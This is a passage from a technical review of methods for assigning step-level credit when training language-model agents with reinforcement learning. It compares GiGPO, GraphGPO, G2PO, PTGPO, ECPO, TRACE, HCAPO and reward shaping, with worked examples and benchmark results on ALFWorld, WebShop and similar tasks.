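| No penalty for drifting from the starting model | −7.0 |
| No tasks from the hardest level | −6.0 |
| Equal weight for each run instead of each token | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for passing some of the tests | −1.8 |

The effect of group size is probably smaller than it looks. The number of updates was the same in both cases, so the agent with eight runs per task also trained on only a quarter of the data. Pu and colleagues trained each variant once, so the smaller differences are especially uncertain.

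The largest loss came from splitting each batch into two updates, not from the reward. This is standard practice, but the second update then uses runs from a slightly older version of the model. The penalty for drift mattered late in training. Without it, the model's outputs lost their variety after about 70 updates and performance on validation tasks levelled off at 81.6%, while the version with the penalty reached 87.3%. A failure of this kind could easily be mistaken for a limit of final rewards.

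CANOPY doesn't show that final rewards beat step rewards, because the partial credit in its last comparison is also given at the end of the run. Pu and colleagues list two methods with finer-grained credit that reached 66% and 73% on the same benchmark, but both used the older Qwen2.5-32B.

The approach also requires many runs. CANOPY used about 259,000 to train on only 90 tasks, with 32 runs per task in each of 90 updates. Whether this is better than a step-level method depends on the resources the environment needs for each run. For software repair, where runs take far more resources, Pu and colleagues reduced the number per task to 16.

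### Easy tasks and hard tasks

LOOP left out the hardest AppWorld tasks, while CANOPY did worse without them. Group size could explain the disagreement. LOOP made six attempts at each task. If the model solves a hard task 5% of the time, only about 26% of groups of six attempts contain a success, so most of the computation on those tasks would be wasted.

In CANOPY's training, groups made up entirely of failed runs disappeared within about ten updates. The agent then began to succeed every time on the easier tasks, so those tasks stopped contributing to the updates. The hardest tasks kept producing a mix of successes and failures for much longer.

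Training on tasks of varying difficulty can partly replace intermediate rewards. Suppose one task is to find a cup, and a longer one is to find, clean and store it. The agent can earn a final reward for finding the cup in the short task, and what it learns makes success on the longer task more likely, without scoring individual steps. This works only if the skills carry over and the task set includes suitable easy tasks.

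### Can the check be trusted?

Checking errors do the most damage when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of its runs and the check wrongly passes 1% of its failures. About half of the rewarded runs are then failures. If one of these failures is the only rewarded run in a group of eight, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other runs −0.38.

Crashes in the environment cause the opposite error, since a good run may receive a zero. Pu and colleagues remove a run if the software around the agent caused the crash, but score it zero if the agent did, for example by writing an endless loop. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching, also removes runs that hit environment errors, along with runs that are very long or reach the maximum number of steps. Removing these long runs stabilizes training, but the agent receives no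 penalty for running out of steps. Another language model judges the agent's answers, so the 0-or-1 reward also depends on that model's accuracy.

AppWorld's tests check the final state of the apps, which is closer to what the user wants than a judge's opinion of the transcript. Many useful tasks have no such test. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a large open-weight model, describes combining automatically checkable rewards with rewards the model assigns by grading its own work against a rubric.

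### Temporary help for larger agents

Its successor, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), was trained on final outcomes for visual tasks such as counting objects and reading charts. For a harder problem, the Kimi team added intermediate rewards and then withdrew them. The model had to learn to act as an orchestrator, which divides a task among several sub-agents that work in parallel. The reward was

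r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the overall result. The term r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. That alone would encourage it to create sub-agents for no good reason, so r_finish rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. Both λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, leaving only the final result.

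If an agent never tries a tool, a temporary bonus for using it can produce enough examples for the final reward to show whether using it helps. Once the bonus ends, the agent no longer gains from using the tool where it doesn't help. But the bonus has to last until the agent can use the tool well, or the final reward will discourage its use again.

The Kimi team also reduced the number of decisions that share the final reward by training only the orchestrator and keeping the sub-agents fixed. It did this because a final answer can be right even when some sub-agents fail, or wrong even when some succeed. On broad search tasks, the resulting system scored 79.0% on a measure that combines the accuracy and completeness of the items found, compared with 72.8% for a single agent.

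Some tasks take too long to run to completion many times. *KLong* (2026) addresses tasks that can take more than 12 hours, which it describes as infeasible for ordinary end-to-end training. It stops each run at a time limit, which rises in stages, and a judge model scores the code written so far against a detailed rubric. The agent can learn from unfinished work, but the quality of its reward depends on how well the rubric measures progress.

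## How can step-level credit be computed from final outcomes?

A final reward scores only the whole run, but a trainer can derive step-level credit by comparing runs. If an agent reaches the same situation in several runs, takes different actions there and gets different outcomes, those outcomes are evidence of how good each action was. This method doesn't require an extra reward or a critic.

The most direct way to get such evidence is to branch, which means generating several continuations from the same point. RTPO does this at every step, so the number of additional steps grows with the square of the run's length. With four continuations from every point, a 10-step run needs up to 220 additional steps and a 50-step run up to 5,100. Feng and colleagues consider this much computation prohibitive. Branching at only a few points takes less computation but leaves most steps without a comparison.

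GiGPO, Feng and colleagues' own method, uses branches that already exist in the runs GRPO compares. These runs all start from the same point and often pass through the same room or web page.

### GiGPO, step by step

1. The agent attempts one task eight times. Each run gets its ordinary GRPO advantage, Aᴱ.
2. The software collects all steps that begin from the same state into a group, including repeat visits within a single run.
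3. For each step t in the group, it adds up the rewards that came afterwards, discounted for delay: Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …
4. It compares these returns within the group: Aˢ = (Rₜ − mean of the group's returns) / F, where F is either their standard deviation or simply 1.
5. It adds the two parts, A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ, and gives the total to every token in the step. Feng and colleagues set ω to 1 without tuning it.

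Their illustration is a page of search results in WebShop. One agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right item and succeeds. Another moves on to the next page of results and fails. The page therefore has three visits from two runs. Suppose the successful agent buys the item, and earns a reward of 1, on the fourth step counting from the wrong click. With γ = 0.95 and F as the standard deviation, the credit is:

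| Action on the results page | Later return | Step part | GRPO part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the right item | 0.95 | +0.81 | +1 | +1.81 |
| Click the wrong item | 0.86 | +0.60 | +1 | +1.60 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | −2.41 |

The right click gets only slightly more credit than the wrong one, because the run with the wrong click recovered. The difference comes entirely from the discount, so with γ = 1 both clicks would receive the same credit.

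Even so, GiGPO improved a great deal on GRPO. These are the success rates with F = 1:

| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.8% | 86.1% | 13.3 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion parameters | 77.6% | 90.2% | 12.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8% | 67.4% | 10.6 |
| WebShop, 7 billion parameters | 66.1% | 75.2% | 9.1 |

GiGPO's additional computation took 0.54 seconds in a training iteration of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. The paper gives the figure as under 0.002%, which is an arithmetic error. GiGPO needs no more runs or GPU memory than GRPO.

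Shared states were common in ALFWorld. Throughout training, fewer than 35% of the distinct states in a group of eight runs occurred only once. Early on, more than a fifth were visited ten or more times, so at least one run must have returned to the same state. By iteration 140, most states were visited six to eight times because all the runs followed much the same route. A shared state doesn't help assign credit if all eight agents choose the same command there, because there is no alternative to compare it with and any difference in their returns comes from something else.

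### Same state, different history

GiGPO compares steps whose current states match, even when the recent history in the agent's prompt differs. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, argue that this distorts the comparison. In the cup task, for example, the agent sees an egg and a spatula at the sink whether or not it is holding the cup. If the software matches states by that text alone, it compares an agent halfway through the task with one that has barely started.

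The agent with the cup then gets extra credit for whatever it does next, and the empty-handed agent gets a penalty. This is a smaller version of the head start in RTPO's three-part formula, so it mostly cancels out of the average update but still adds noise.

Comparing only steps with identical histories would remove this noise, but few such steps exist. About 19% of steps in ALFWorld and 9% in WebShop had a match when the history covered four earlier states, and training on exact matches alone failed.

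HGPO, a method by He and colleagues, therefore makes several comparisons for each step. One uses all visits to the current state, the next uses only visits that also share the previous state, and so on. HGPO then averages the comparisons, giving closer matches more weight. With two earlier states, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting the closest matches more heavily than this usually lowered success, probably because so few visits match that closely.

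On average across tasks and measures, HGPO beat GiGPO by about 3 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by less than 1 point with a 7-billion-parameter model. He et al. suggest that the smaller model takes longer, more repetitive routes, so there is more to correct.

Lengthening the history in the prompt from two steps to four is a simpler change than HGPO's grouping and helped the smaller model at least as much. It raised plain GiGPO's success rate by 3.1 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop, while HGPO's grouping added 2.6 and 5.0 points with the history kept at two steps.

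### Joining the runs into a graph

GiGPO credits each step according to how its run ended, which can be misleading. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) found that early in ALFWorld training, about 22% of the steps in failed runs brought the agent closer to the goal, while about 65% of the steps in successful runs did not.

Their method, GraphGPO, merges all the runs at a task into one graph. Each distinct state becomes a node, and each action becomes an arrow to the next state. The software then finds the shortest route from every state to success, even if the route combines parts of different runs. An action that leads from state s to state s′ earns

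r · ω^(d(s′) + 1)

where r is the reward for success, d(s′) is the number of steps from s′ to success, and ω is a discount between 0 and 1. (It is unrelated to the weight ω in GiGPO.) If no observed route leads from s′ to success, d(s′) is one more than the largest distance in the graph. GraphGPO standardizes these rewards among the actions leaving the same state and adds the GRPO advantage.

In the WebShop example, the right item's page is one step from success, the results page is two steps away, and the wrong item's page is three. The next page of results has no route to success, so its distance is four. With ω = 0.95, the step part is +1.34 for the right item, −0.29 for the wrong item and −1.05 for the next page. The wrong click now has a negative step part, but its total is still +0.71 after adding GRPO's +1.

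GraphGPO did especially well on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A 3-billion-parameter model that sees images of the board solved 87.0% of puzzles when trained with GraphGPO, compared with 76.9% with GiGPO and 67.1% with GRPO. Sokoban suits the method because the same push from the same position always has the same result. Building the graph and computing the credit took about 0.13 seconds per iteration.

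Mistaking different states for the same one is more harmful here than in GiGPO. Suppose one agent reaches the sink empty-handed, another reaches it with the cup, and the software merges the two states. The graph then contains a route to success that begins with walking to the sink empty-handed and continues with washing a cup the agent never picked up. Walking to the sink too early would receive credit for progress, and averaging over more runs wouldn't remove the error. Cheng and colleagues' ALFWorld prompt lists the agent's location and the object in its hand, which should prevent this particular mistake if the matching uses that information.

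### Shortest route or average result?

A shortest route may also be a fluke. If eight runs pass through a state and only one of them succeeds, the graph still treats success as a few steps away. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use averages instead. Their method, G2PO, values each state by the mean discounted return of all visits to it, and credits an action with the change in value:

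δ = V(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose all eight runs reach the dining table where the cup is. In five runs the agent takes the cup, and four of those succeed. In the other three it walks away and fails. Ignoring discounting, the value of being at the table is 4/8 = 0.5, and the value of holding the cup is 4/5 = 0.8. Taking the cup therefore gets a credit of +0.3 in all five runs, including the one that later failed. Averaging n independent outcomes also reduces the variance of a state's estimated value to 1/n of a single outcome's variance.

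This is the same quantity that a critic provides in GAE with λ = 0, but G2PO gets the values by counting instead of training a second model. Unlike a trained critic, which can generalize to states it has never seen, G2PO can learn about a state only from runs that visited it. If a run spends twenty steps in states that no other run visited and then fails, those states all have the same value (again ignoring discounting), so the steps between them get zero credit and the step where the run left the others gets all the blame.

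GiGPO standardizes credit separately at each state, which can make a trivial choice look as important as a decisive one. G2PO also standardizes δ over all the steps in all eight runs, so that larger changes in value earn more credit. It adds the usual GRPO advantage and a local comparison among the actions at each state. The whole calculation takes about one second per iteration.

G2PO still averages only over the runs that visited a given state. Suppose a single run passes through state S, reaches a state X that seven other runs also visit, and then fails. Four of the eight runs through X succeed. G2PO gives S a value of 0 because its only visitor failed. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives S nearly the same value as X, because an agent at S could reach X and then continue as any of the eight runs did.

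Their method sets the value of success to 1 and the value of failure to 0, then requires every other state's value to agree with the values of the states that follow it:

V(s) = β · Σₐ μ(a | s) · Σₓ P(x | s, a) · V(x)

Here μ(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in state s, P(x | s, a) is how often this led to state x, and β is a discount. Each state contributes one linear equation, called a Bellman equation, which gives the method its name. The software solves all the equations at once. The credit for an action is its advantage, Q − V.

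This closure spreads evidence as far as GraphGPO does, but it gives common outcomes more weight than rare ones. Ren and colleagues prove that a suitable shift towards actions with positive credit can't lower the discounted chance of success under the observed frequencies. Those frequencies come from a handful of runs, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the real environment. Merging states that look alike but differ would also create false routes here. On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method scored 5.59 points above the strongest competitor.

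### Separating an action from what follows it

An agent may take the same action in the same state in two runs and get different outcomes because of what it did later. GiGPO then gives that action different credit in the two runs. *PTGPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the action's effect from the effects of later actions with a prefix tree, which groups runs by the sequence of actions taken after a shared state.

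For example, suppose four runs reach the same state. In two of them, the agent picks up a cup. One of these agents then walks to the sink and succeeds, while the other wanders off and fails. The other two agents leave without the cup and fail. The average return is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GiGPO's step part for picking up the cup is +1.73 in the successful run and −0.58 in the failed one.

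PTGPO credits each new action with the change in the average return:

| Action | Average return before → after | Credit, divided by 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 0.25 → 0.5 | +0.58 |
| Then walk to the sink | 0.5 → 1 | +1.15 |
| Then wander off | 0.5 → 0 | −1.15 |
| Leave without the cup | 0.25 → 0 | −0.58 |

The credits in each run still add up to GiGPO's figure, for instance 0.58 + 1.15 = 1.73, but they now go to the actions that made the difference. GiGPO's credit for picking up the cup also averages +0.58 over the two runs, but the model wrote different reasoning each time, so GiGPO encourages one wording and discourages the other for no good reason.

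An action can belong to several trees, one for each shared state it follows, and PTGPO adds up its credits from all of them. On ALFWorld, PTGPO reached 80% success after about 75 updates and GiGPO after about 105, while GRPO had not reached it after 160. The credit calculation added 1.7 seconds to an iteration that otherwise took about 211. Limiting the trees to two actions reduced final success from 92.6% to 87.6%, still above GiGPO's 84.8%. Part of the gain may therefore come simply from giving the same command the same credit.

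### One lucky success

None of these comparisons is reliable if an action has been tried only once. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a state that eight runs visit. Seven runs take action A, and six of them succeed. The other run takes action B and succeeds. Seven of the eight runs succeed, so the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Without discounting, GiGPO gives B a step credit of (1 − 0.875) / 0.33, or about +0.38. A gets +0.38 in each of its six successes and −2.65 in its one failure, an average of about −0.05, so the update favours B based on a single attempt.

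Li and colleagues call this pattern "divergent anchor bias", but it is mainly noise. Suppose B's true success rate is 50%. When B fails and A's results are the same as before, B gets −1.73. Averaged over successes and failures, B's credit is about −0.68, so GiGPO would correctly discourage it over many batches.

The noise can still disrupt training, especially in the later stages. As the agent improves, it settles on one action in most states and tries others only occasionally, which leaves little evidence about the others. The proportion of shared states with this imbalance rose from 9% to 28% during training.

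Li and colleagues' remedy, ECPO, first pools all visits in which the agent chose the same action. It then pulls each action's average return towards the average for the state:

adjusted return = (n × action's average + κ × state's average) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of times the agent tried the action and κ is 2. This adjustment, called shrinkage, affects rarely tried actions most. B's average falls from 1 to 0.917, while A's rises only from 0.857 to 0.861.

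ECPO next subtracts the state's average and divides by the standard deviation of the adjusted returns, counting each action once. The division rescales small differences to a standard size, which largely undoes the shrinkage. B ends up with +1.34, compared with +1.40 without shrinkage and +0.38 under GiGPO.

What protects the update in this example is ECPO's variance gate, a weight that multiplies the step credit:

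gate = tanh(number of visits / 2) × between / (between + within)

"Between" is the variance in returns explained by the choice of action, and "within" is the variance among runs that took the same action. Here "between" is about 0.002 and "within" is about 0.107, because nearly all the variation comes from A's one failure. With eight visits, the tanh factor is almost 1, so the gate is about 0.02.

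| Step credit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | −0.05 on average | +0.38 |
| ECPO after shrinkage and rescaling | −0.45 | +1.34 |
| ECPO after the gate | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| ECPO with the gate's minimum of 0.5 | −0.22 | +0.67 |

The last row matters because Li and colleagues didn't let the gate close that far in their experiments. They ignored step credit at shared states before depth 7. From depth 7 on, they raised the gate to at least 0.5 wherever the state passed some basic checks. With that setting, B would receive more credit than under GiGPO.

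The gate can also be high when there is little evidence. If only two agents visit a state, choose different actions and get different results, the variance within each action is zero and the gate is about 0.76, even though each action was tried only once.

ECPO nevertheless did better than GiGPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rose from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. With 7 billion parameters, the gain on ALFWorld was only 1.1 points, less than the spread between training runs. Late in training, the reward also fluctuated less.

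Pooling and shrinkage without the gate reached 89.8% on ALFWorld with the smaller model, and the gate without them reached 89.6%. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of pooling and shrinkage, but pooling may matter more because the rescaling removes most of the shrinkage. PTGPO's results also suggest that thin evidence isn't the main problem. PTGPO worked best when it split any group of two or more visits. Requiring at least eight visits made the averages more reliable, but ALFWorld success fell to 84.3%.

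### How much do the repairs add?

Each of these papers compared its method with GiGPO. The table gives GiGPO's success rate in that comparison, followed by the new method's. The HGPO results use a history of two steps.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGPO | 90.2 → 92.8 | 66.5 → 71.5 | 93.3 → 95.4 | 77.6 → 78.5 |
| GraphGPO | 90.9 → 92.7 | 73.8 → 78.7 | 94.3 → 95.3 | 78.4 → 80.3 |
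| G2PO | 86.7 → 95.0 | 67.4 → 71.2 | 90.8 → 96.9 | 75.2 → 78.3 |
| PTGPO | 84.8 → 92.6 | 67.5 → 74.3 | 91.9 → 96.0 | 70.5 → 82.0 |
| ECPO | 87.5 → 92.7 | 64.6 → 71.9 | 90.8 → 91.9 | 72.4 → 74.7 |

All five methods beat GiGPO in every column, but the table isn't enough to rank them. GiGPO's score on ALFWorld with the smaller model varies by about six points between papers, which is more than some of the improvements. The five methods score within about 2.5 points of one another in that column.

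GiGPO's lead over GRPO also depends on how well GRPO does. When Cheng and colleagues ran both, GiGPO led by 13.0 and 10.9 points on ALFWorld, much as in the original paper. On WebShop, where their GRPO scored far higher than Feng and colleagues' did, GiGPO led by only 2.5 points with the smaller model and 3.4 with the larger one.

The papers also disagree about whether step-level comparisons still need the GRPO part. Feng and colleagues found that removing it from GiGPO hurt substantially. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, removing it made almost no difference on ALFWorld but cut success on Sokoban from 76.9% to 62.5%. HGPO leaves it out, and adding it lowered success on ALFWorld. The results may differ because the share of steps with a good comparison varies. If nearly every step has one, the score for the whole run adds mostly noise, but it is the only signal for a step without one.

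### Where runs rarely meet

ALFWorld and WebShop suit these methods unusually well because their states are short texts or pages from a fixed set, and an agent can easily return to one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, only about 8% of steps in ALFWorld and 12% in WebShop started from a state that was visited only once.

States recur less often in AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps: the average state was visited only about twice across the eight runs. With a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO succeeded on 24.8% of tasks, GiGPO on 25.7% and G2PO on 27.6%. GiGPO therefore led GRPO by about one point, compared with more than ten on ALFWorld.

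ECPO also beat GiGPO by only about one point on questions that the agent answered with a search engine. Li and colleagues attribute this to shorter runs with fewer repeated states. The agent also writes its own search queries, so two runs can easily receive different results.

Shared states should be rarer still in open-ended writing, where every sentence changes the text the next one has to follow. Large codebases pose a similar problem. If two agents fix the same bug with slightly different edits, their files differ from then on, even though both agents are equally close to finishing. The experiments on these methods don't include either kind of task.

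When no state recurs, GiGPO's step-level term is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. When only a few states are shared, a method like G2PO in effect assigns credit to the stretch of steps between two shared states. That stretch is closer in length to a skill, the level at which HiPER adds credit, than to a single step.

Feng and colleagues suggest matching states that are similar instead of identical, for example by comparing numerical representations of their text. This would produce more comparisons, but also more of the false matches that GraphGPO and the Bellman closure can turn into false routes. Two versions of a codebase that differ by one character may look almost identical even though only one of them runs. Branching avoids the matching problem but requires running additional steps.

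## Where do explicit step rewards come from, and do they help?

Comparing runs can assign credit to individual steps only where at least two runs reach the same situation. A step reward scores the step itself, so it doesn't need that overlap. In most of the experiments below, step rewards helped when training also kept the final reward, but badly chosen ones could undo the whole gain.

### Milestones and correct tool calls

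Some environments track progress themselves, so they can reward each milestone as well as the final success. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained agents in TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. In one game, the agent has to take a keycard from a case, use it to unlock a chest, open the chest and take out a calendar.

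For tool-using agents, a rule can check each call against a reference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Klear-AgentForge*. They picked tasks with a known sequence of correct calls, gave the model the task and the calls so far, and had it write the next one. The reward was 1 if the format, tool name and every argument matched the reference, and 0 otherwise, so each call became a separate problem with an immediate reward. They combined this with ordinary training on final rewards.

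Exact matching suits only tasks with one correct solution, since a different but valid call gets no reward. The evidence that it helps is also limited. In simulated customer service, scores rose from 32.0 after imitation learning to 41.5 in the final *Klear-AgentForge* model on airline tasks, and from 54.8 to 56.7 on retail tasks, but there is no comparison with a model trained on final rewards alone.

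Rules can be looser and leave the wording of a search query to the agent. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (2025), which introduced MT-GRPO, Zeng, Wei and colleagues rewarded a question-answering agent when a search ran correctly and when the results contained the right answer.

### Step rewards that cancel out

A reward for a milestone can change what the agent should do. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 each time it picks up a cup and 1 for putting the clean cup away. It earns 1.2 if it picks the cup up once and finishes the task, but 4 if it spends 40 steps picking the cup up and putting it down.

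Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, prevents this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a step from s to s′ earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the normal reward. Over two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle situation cancels, as do all the intermediate potentials in a longer run. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves the best policy unchanged.

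In the cup example, let the potential be 0.2 while the agent holds the cup and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. Picking up the cup earns 0.2 and putting it down loses 0.2, so repeating the two gains nothing. The original reward had no such deduction, and most hand-written step rewards have none either.

Because of this cancellation, shaping has no effect if GRPO compares the total rewards of runs with γ = 1. All runs at a task start from the same situation, so shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The extra rewards matter only if training credits each step with the rewards that come after it. From step t onwards, they add up to −Φ(sₜ), so the step's credit is the final reward minus Φ(sₜ). The potential then acts as a critic, and it reduces noise if it is close to the expected final reward.

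### Training a model to score steps

A process reward model can score steps that no written rule covers, but it needs training data. AgentPRM, which Sanjiban Choudhury proposed in 2025, estimates how promising a step is from the outcomes of sampled runs, then trains a model to predict those estimates.

*RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead fits its scores to finished runs. A 3-billion-parameter model reads the context and action at each step and outputs a score between −1 and 1. Training pushes the sum of a run's scores towards its final reward. As in Jia and colleagues' theorem, a correct total determines the individual scores only where different runs pass through the same situations.

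Preference training offers another way to get step scores. In direct preference optimization, a model learns to favour the better of two outputs, and its implied reward for an action is

β · log [ π_φ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

where π_φ is the model trained on preferences, π_ref is a reference model and β is a constant. If the trained model gives a command a probability of 40% and the reference gives it 20%, the reward is β log 2. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so a preference between two whole runs implies a reward for every step in them. iStar, the method in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), applies this to agents, alternating between training the scoring model and training the agent. People don't have to label any steps, but the preferences still concern whole runs, so the division among steps is again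 an inference.

### Is the answer easier to predict after the step?

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to find short answers by searching through documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far, and the software records how much probability the copy gives to the correct answer. The remaining gap, d, is minus the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. A step earns

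log(d before the step / d after the step)

Halving the gap therefore gives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, however large the gap was. For example, raising the average log-probability from −5.12 to −1.57 gives 1.18, while raising it from −10.66 to −7.11 gives 0.41. The two increases are almost the same size, but the first closes 69% of the gap and the second closes 33%.

These rewards add up to log(d at the start / d at the end), so an agent can't raise the total by adding detours. They resemble potential-based shaping but don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, because d at the end differs between runs. An agent that gathers good evidence keeps its reward even if its final answer is wrong. Tao and colleagues intend this because failed runs often contain useful searches. They keep the final reward in the update to favour correct answers.

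In one example, the agent had to find out who manages a suicide-prevention programme for the rail industry. It searched, opened two pages that didn't contain the answer, and then opened one that named the manager. The middle column below shows the credits that Tao and colleagues report.

| Step | Credit from the change in the gap | Credit after looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Search | +1.63 | +0.06 |
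| Open a page without the answer | −1.03 | +0.82 |
| Open another page without it | −1.04 | +2.11 |
| Open the page with the answer | +6.05 | +6.05 |

The last column applies the look-ahead from their training. A search often only lists links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one, so each step receives a weighted average of its own credit and the next two steps' credit, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The column leaves out a further term for the final result. In this run, the look-ahead works badly and gives the two useless pages more credit than the search that found the right one.

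The frozen model's scores can also penalize the wrong step. In another run, the agent searched an incomplete page for the surname "Bush" and found no matches. The search was reasonable, but the agent wrongly concluded from the result that none of three women had the surname, when two did. The search step still received −4.05, because the missing match had already lowered the probability the frozen model assigned to the correct answer.

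Despite such errors, TRACE did better than the alternatives on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 33.0 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 42.6 |

The final reward alone accounts for most of the improvement. With the smaller model, GRPO gained 22.8 points and TRACE added another 5.6. GiGPO did worse than GRPO, which fits the earlier finding that GiGPO's comparisons add little when agents write their own search queries.

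TRACE's advantage also depended on its settings. The smaller model scored 28.9, slightly below GRPO, when the look-ahead was too long, and 31.1 when the step credits had too much weight. Tao and colleagues trained each variant once, so small differences mean little. They also doubt that the probability of a reference answer would measure progress well on tasks with long outputs, such as a patch that changes several files.

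### Judging an action in hindsight

Another way to evaluate a step is to ask whether the action looks more likely once the run is known to have succeeded. Hindsight credit assignment, an older method from reinforcement learning, measures this with the ratio

ρ = h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

where π is the probability the agent gave the action at the time and h is its probability among the runs that went on to succeed. By Bayes' rule, for a reward of 0 or 1,

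ρ = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

A ratio above 1 therefore means the action raised the chance of success. In the earlier example, where walking to the sink raised the chance from 60% to 70%, the ratio is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17.

*GraphHCA* (2026) notes that the hard part is estimating h. The older method trained an additional model for this. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which uses the agent's own model instead. HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and computes the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. This step only scores existing text, and it took about 8.3% of the training time.

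HCAPO doesn't divide by the action's probability without hindsight, though. It divides by the average hindsight score of all the steps in the run, which is a different quantity. Suppose the run's average is 0.8, and take two of its steps:

| Action | Score without hindsight | Score with hindsight | True ratio | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the closed cabinet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.19 |
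| Look for the cup on the dining table | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.75 |

These scores are invented, but they show how an obvious action can earn more credit than an informative one. HCAPO then multiplies its ratio by the discounted final reward. In a failed run that reward is zero, so the useful steps get the same hindsight credit as the fatal one. Tan and colleagues add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage and ignore negative hindsight credit in successful runs.

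With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. GiGPO reached 90.8% and 72.8%, and HCAPO's lead over it is smaller than the spread between training runs. All the comparison figures come from earlier papers rather than new runs. Smoothing the hindsight credit across neighbouring steps raised HCAPO's ALFWorld success rate to 96.9%.

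Unlike GiGPO, HCAPO doesn't need different runs to reach the same state. Its advantage was also small on search tasks, where this difference should matter most. Across seven sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3% with HCAPO and 47.2% with GiGPO. Tan and colleagues also warn that a small model may judge its own actions poorly.

### More rewards, different algorithms

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied how often rewards arrive while keeping the games and the 7-billion-parameter model the same. They compared PPO with RLOO, which has no critic and instead scores each run against the average of the other runs on the same task. The untrained model won 29% of games.

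| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (final reward only) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.89 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

With PPO, the middle reward density removed the entire gain from training, and the highest density gave the best result. With RLOO, the middle density worked as well as the highest. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that RLOO is less sensitive to density, but this holds only between the two denser settings. Switching from a final reward alone to denser rewards raised RLOO's success rate by 20 points.

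So no single reward density was best for both algorithms. The exact pattern is less certain, because each figure comes from 100 test games, with a standard error of about 5 points, and Wang and Ammanabrolu report no repeated training runs. The denser schemes also changed which actions earned rewards, as well as how many did, and this might explain PPO's dip in the middle setting.

The choice of algorithm can matter more than how dense the rewards are. On another set of TextWorld games, PPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15% to 88%, while RLOO raised it to 51% and GRPO to only 18%.

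Wang and Ammanabrolu also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO to fix bugs and add features in real software projects:

| Reward | Score on test tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 4.0% |
| 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of tests passed | 22% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B, a smaller model | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

The paper calls the share of tests passed a dense reward, but this reward gives partial credit for the finished work without identifying which steps helped. The result therefore supports partial credit more than step rewards. Even that support is limited, because one method was trained on the share of tests passed, which was also the evaluation score, and there were only 25 test tasks.

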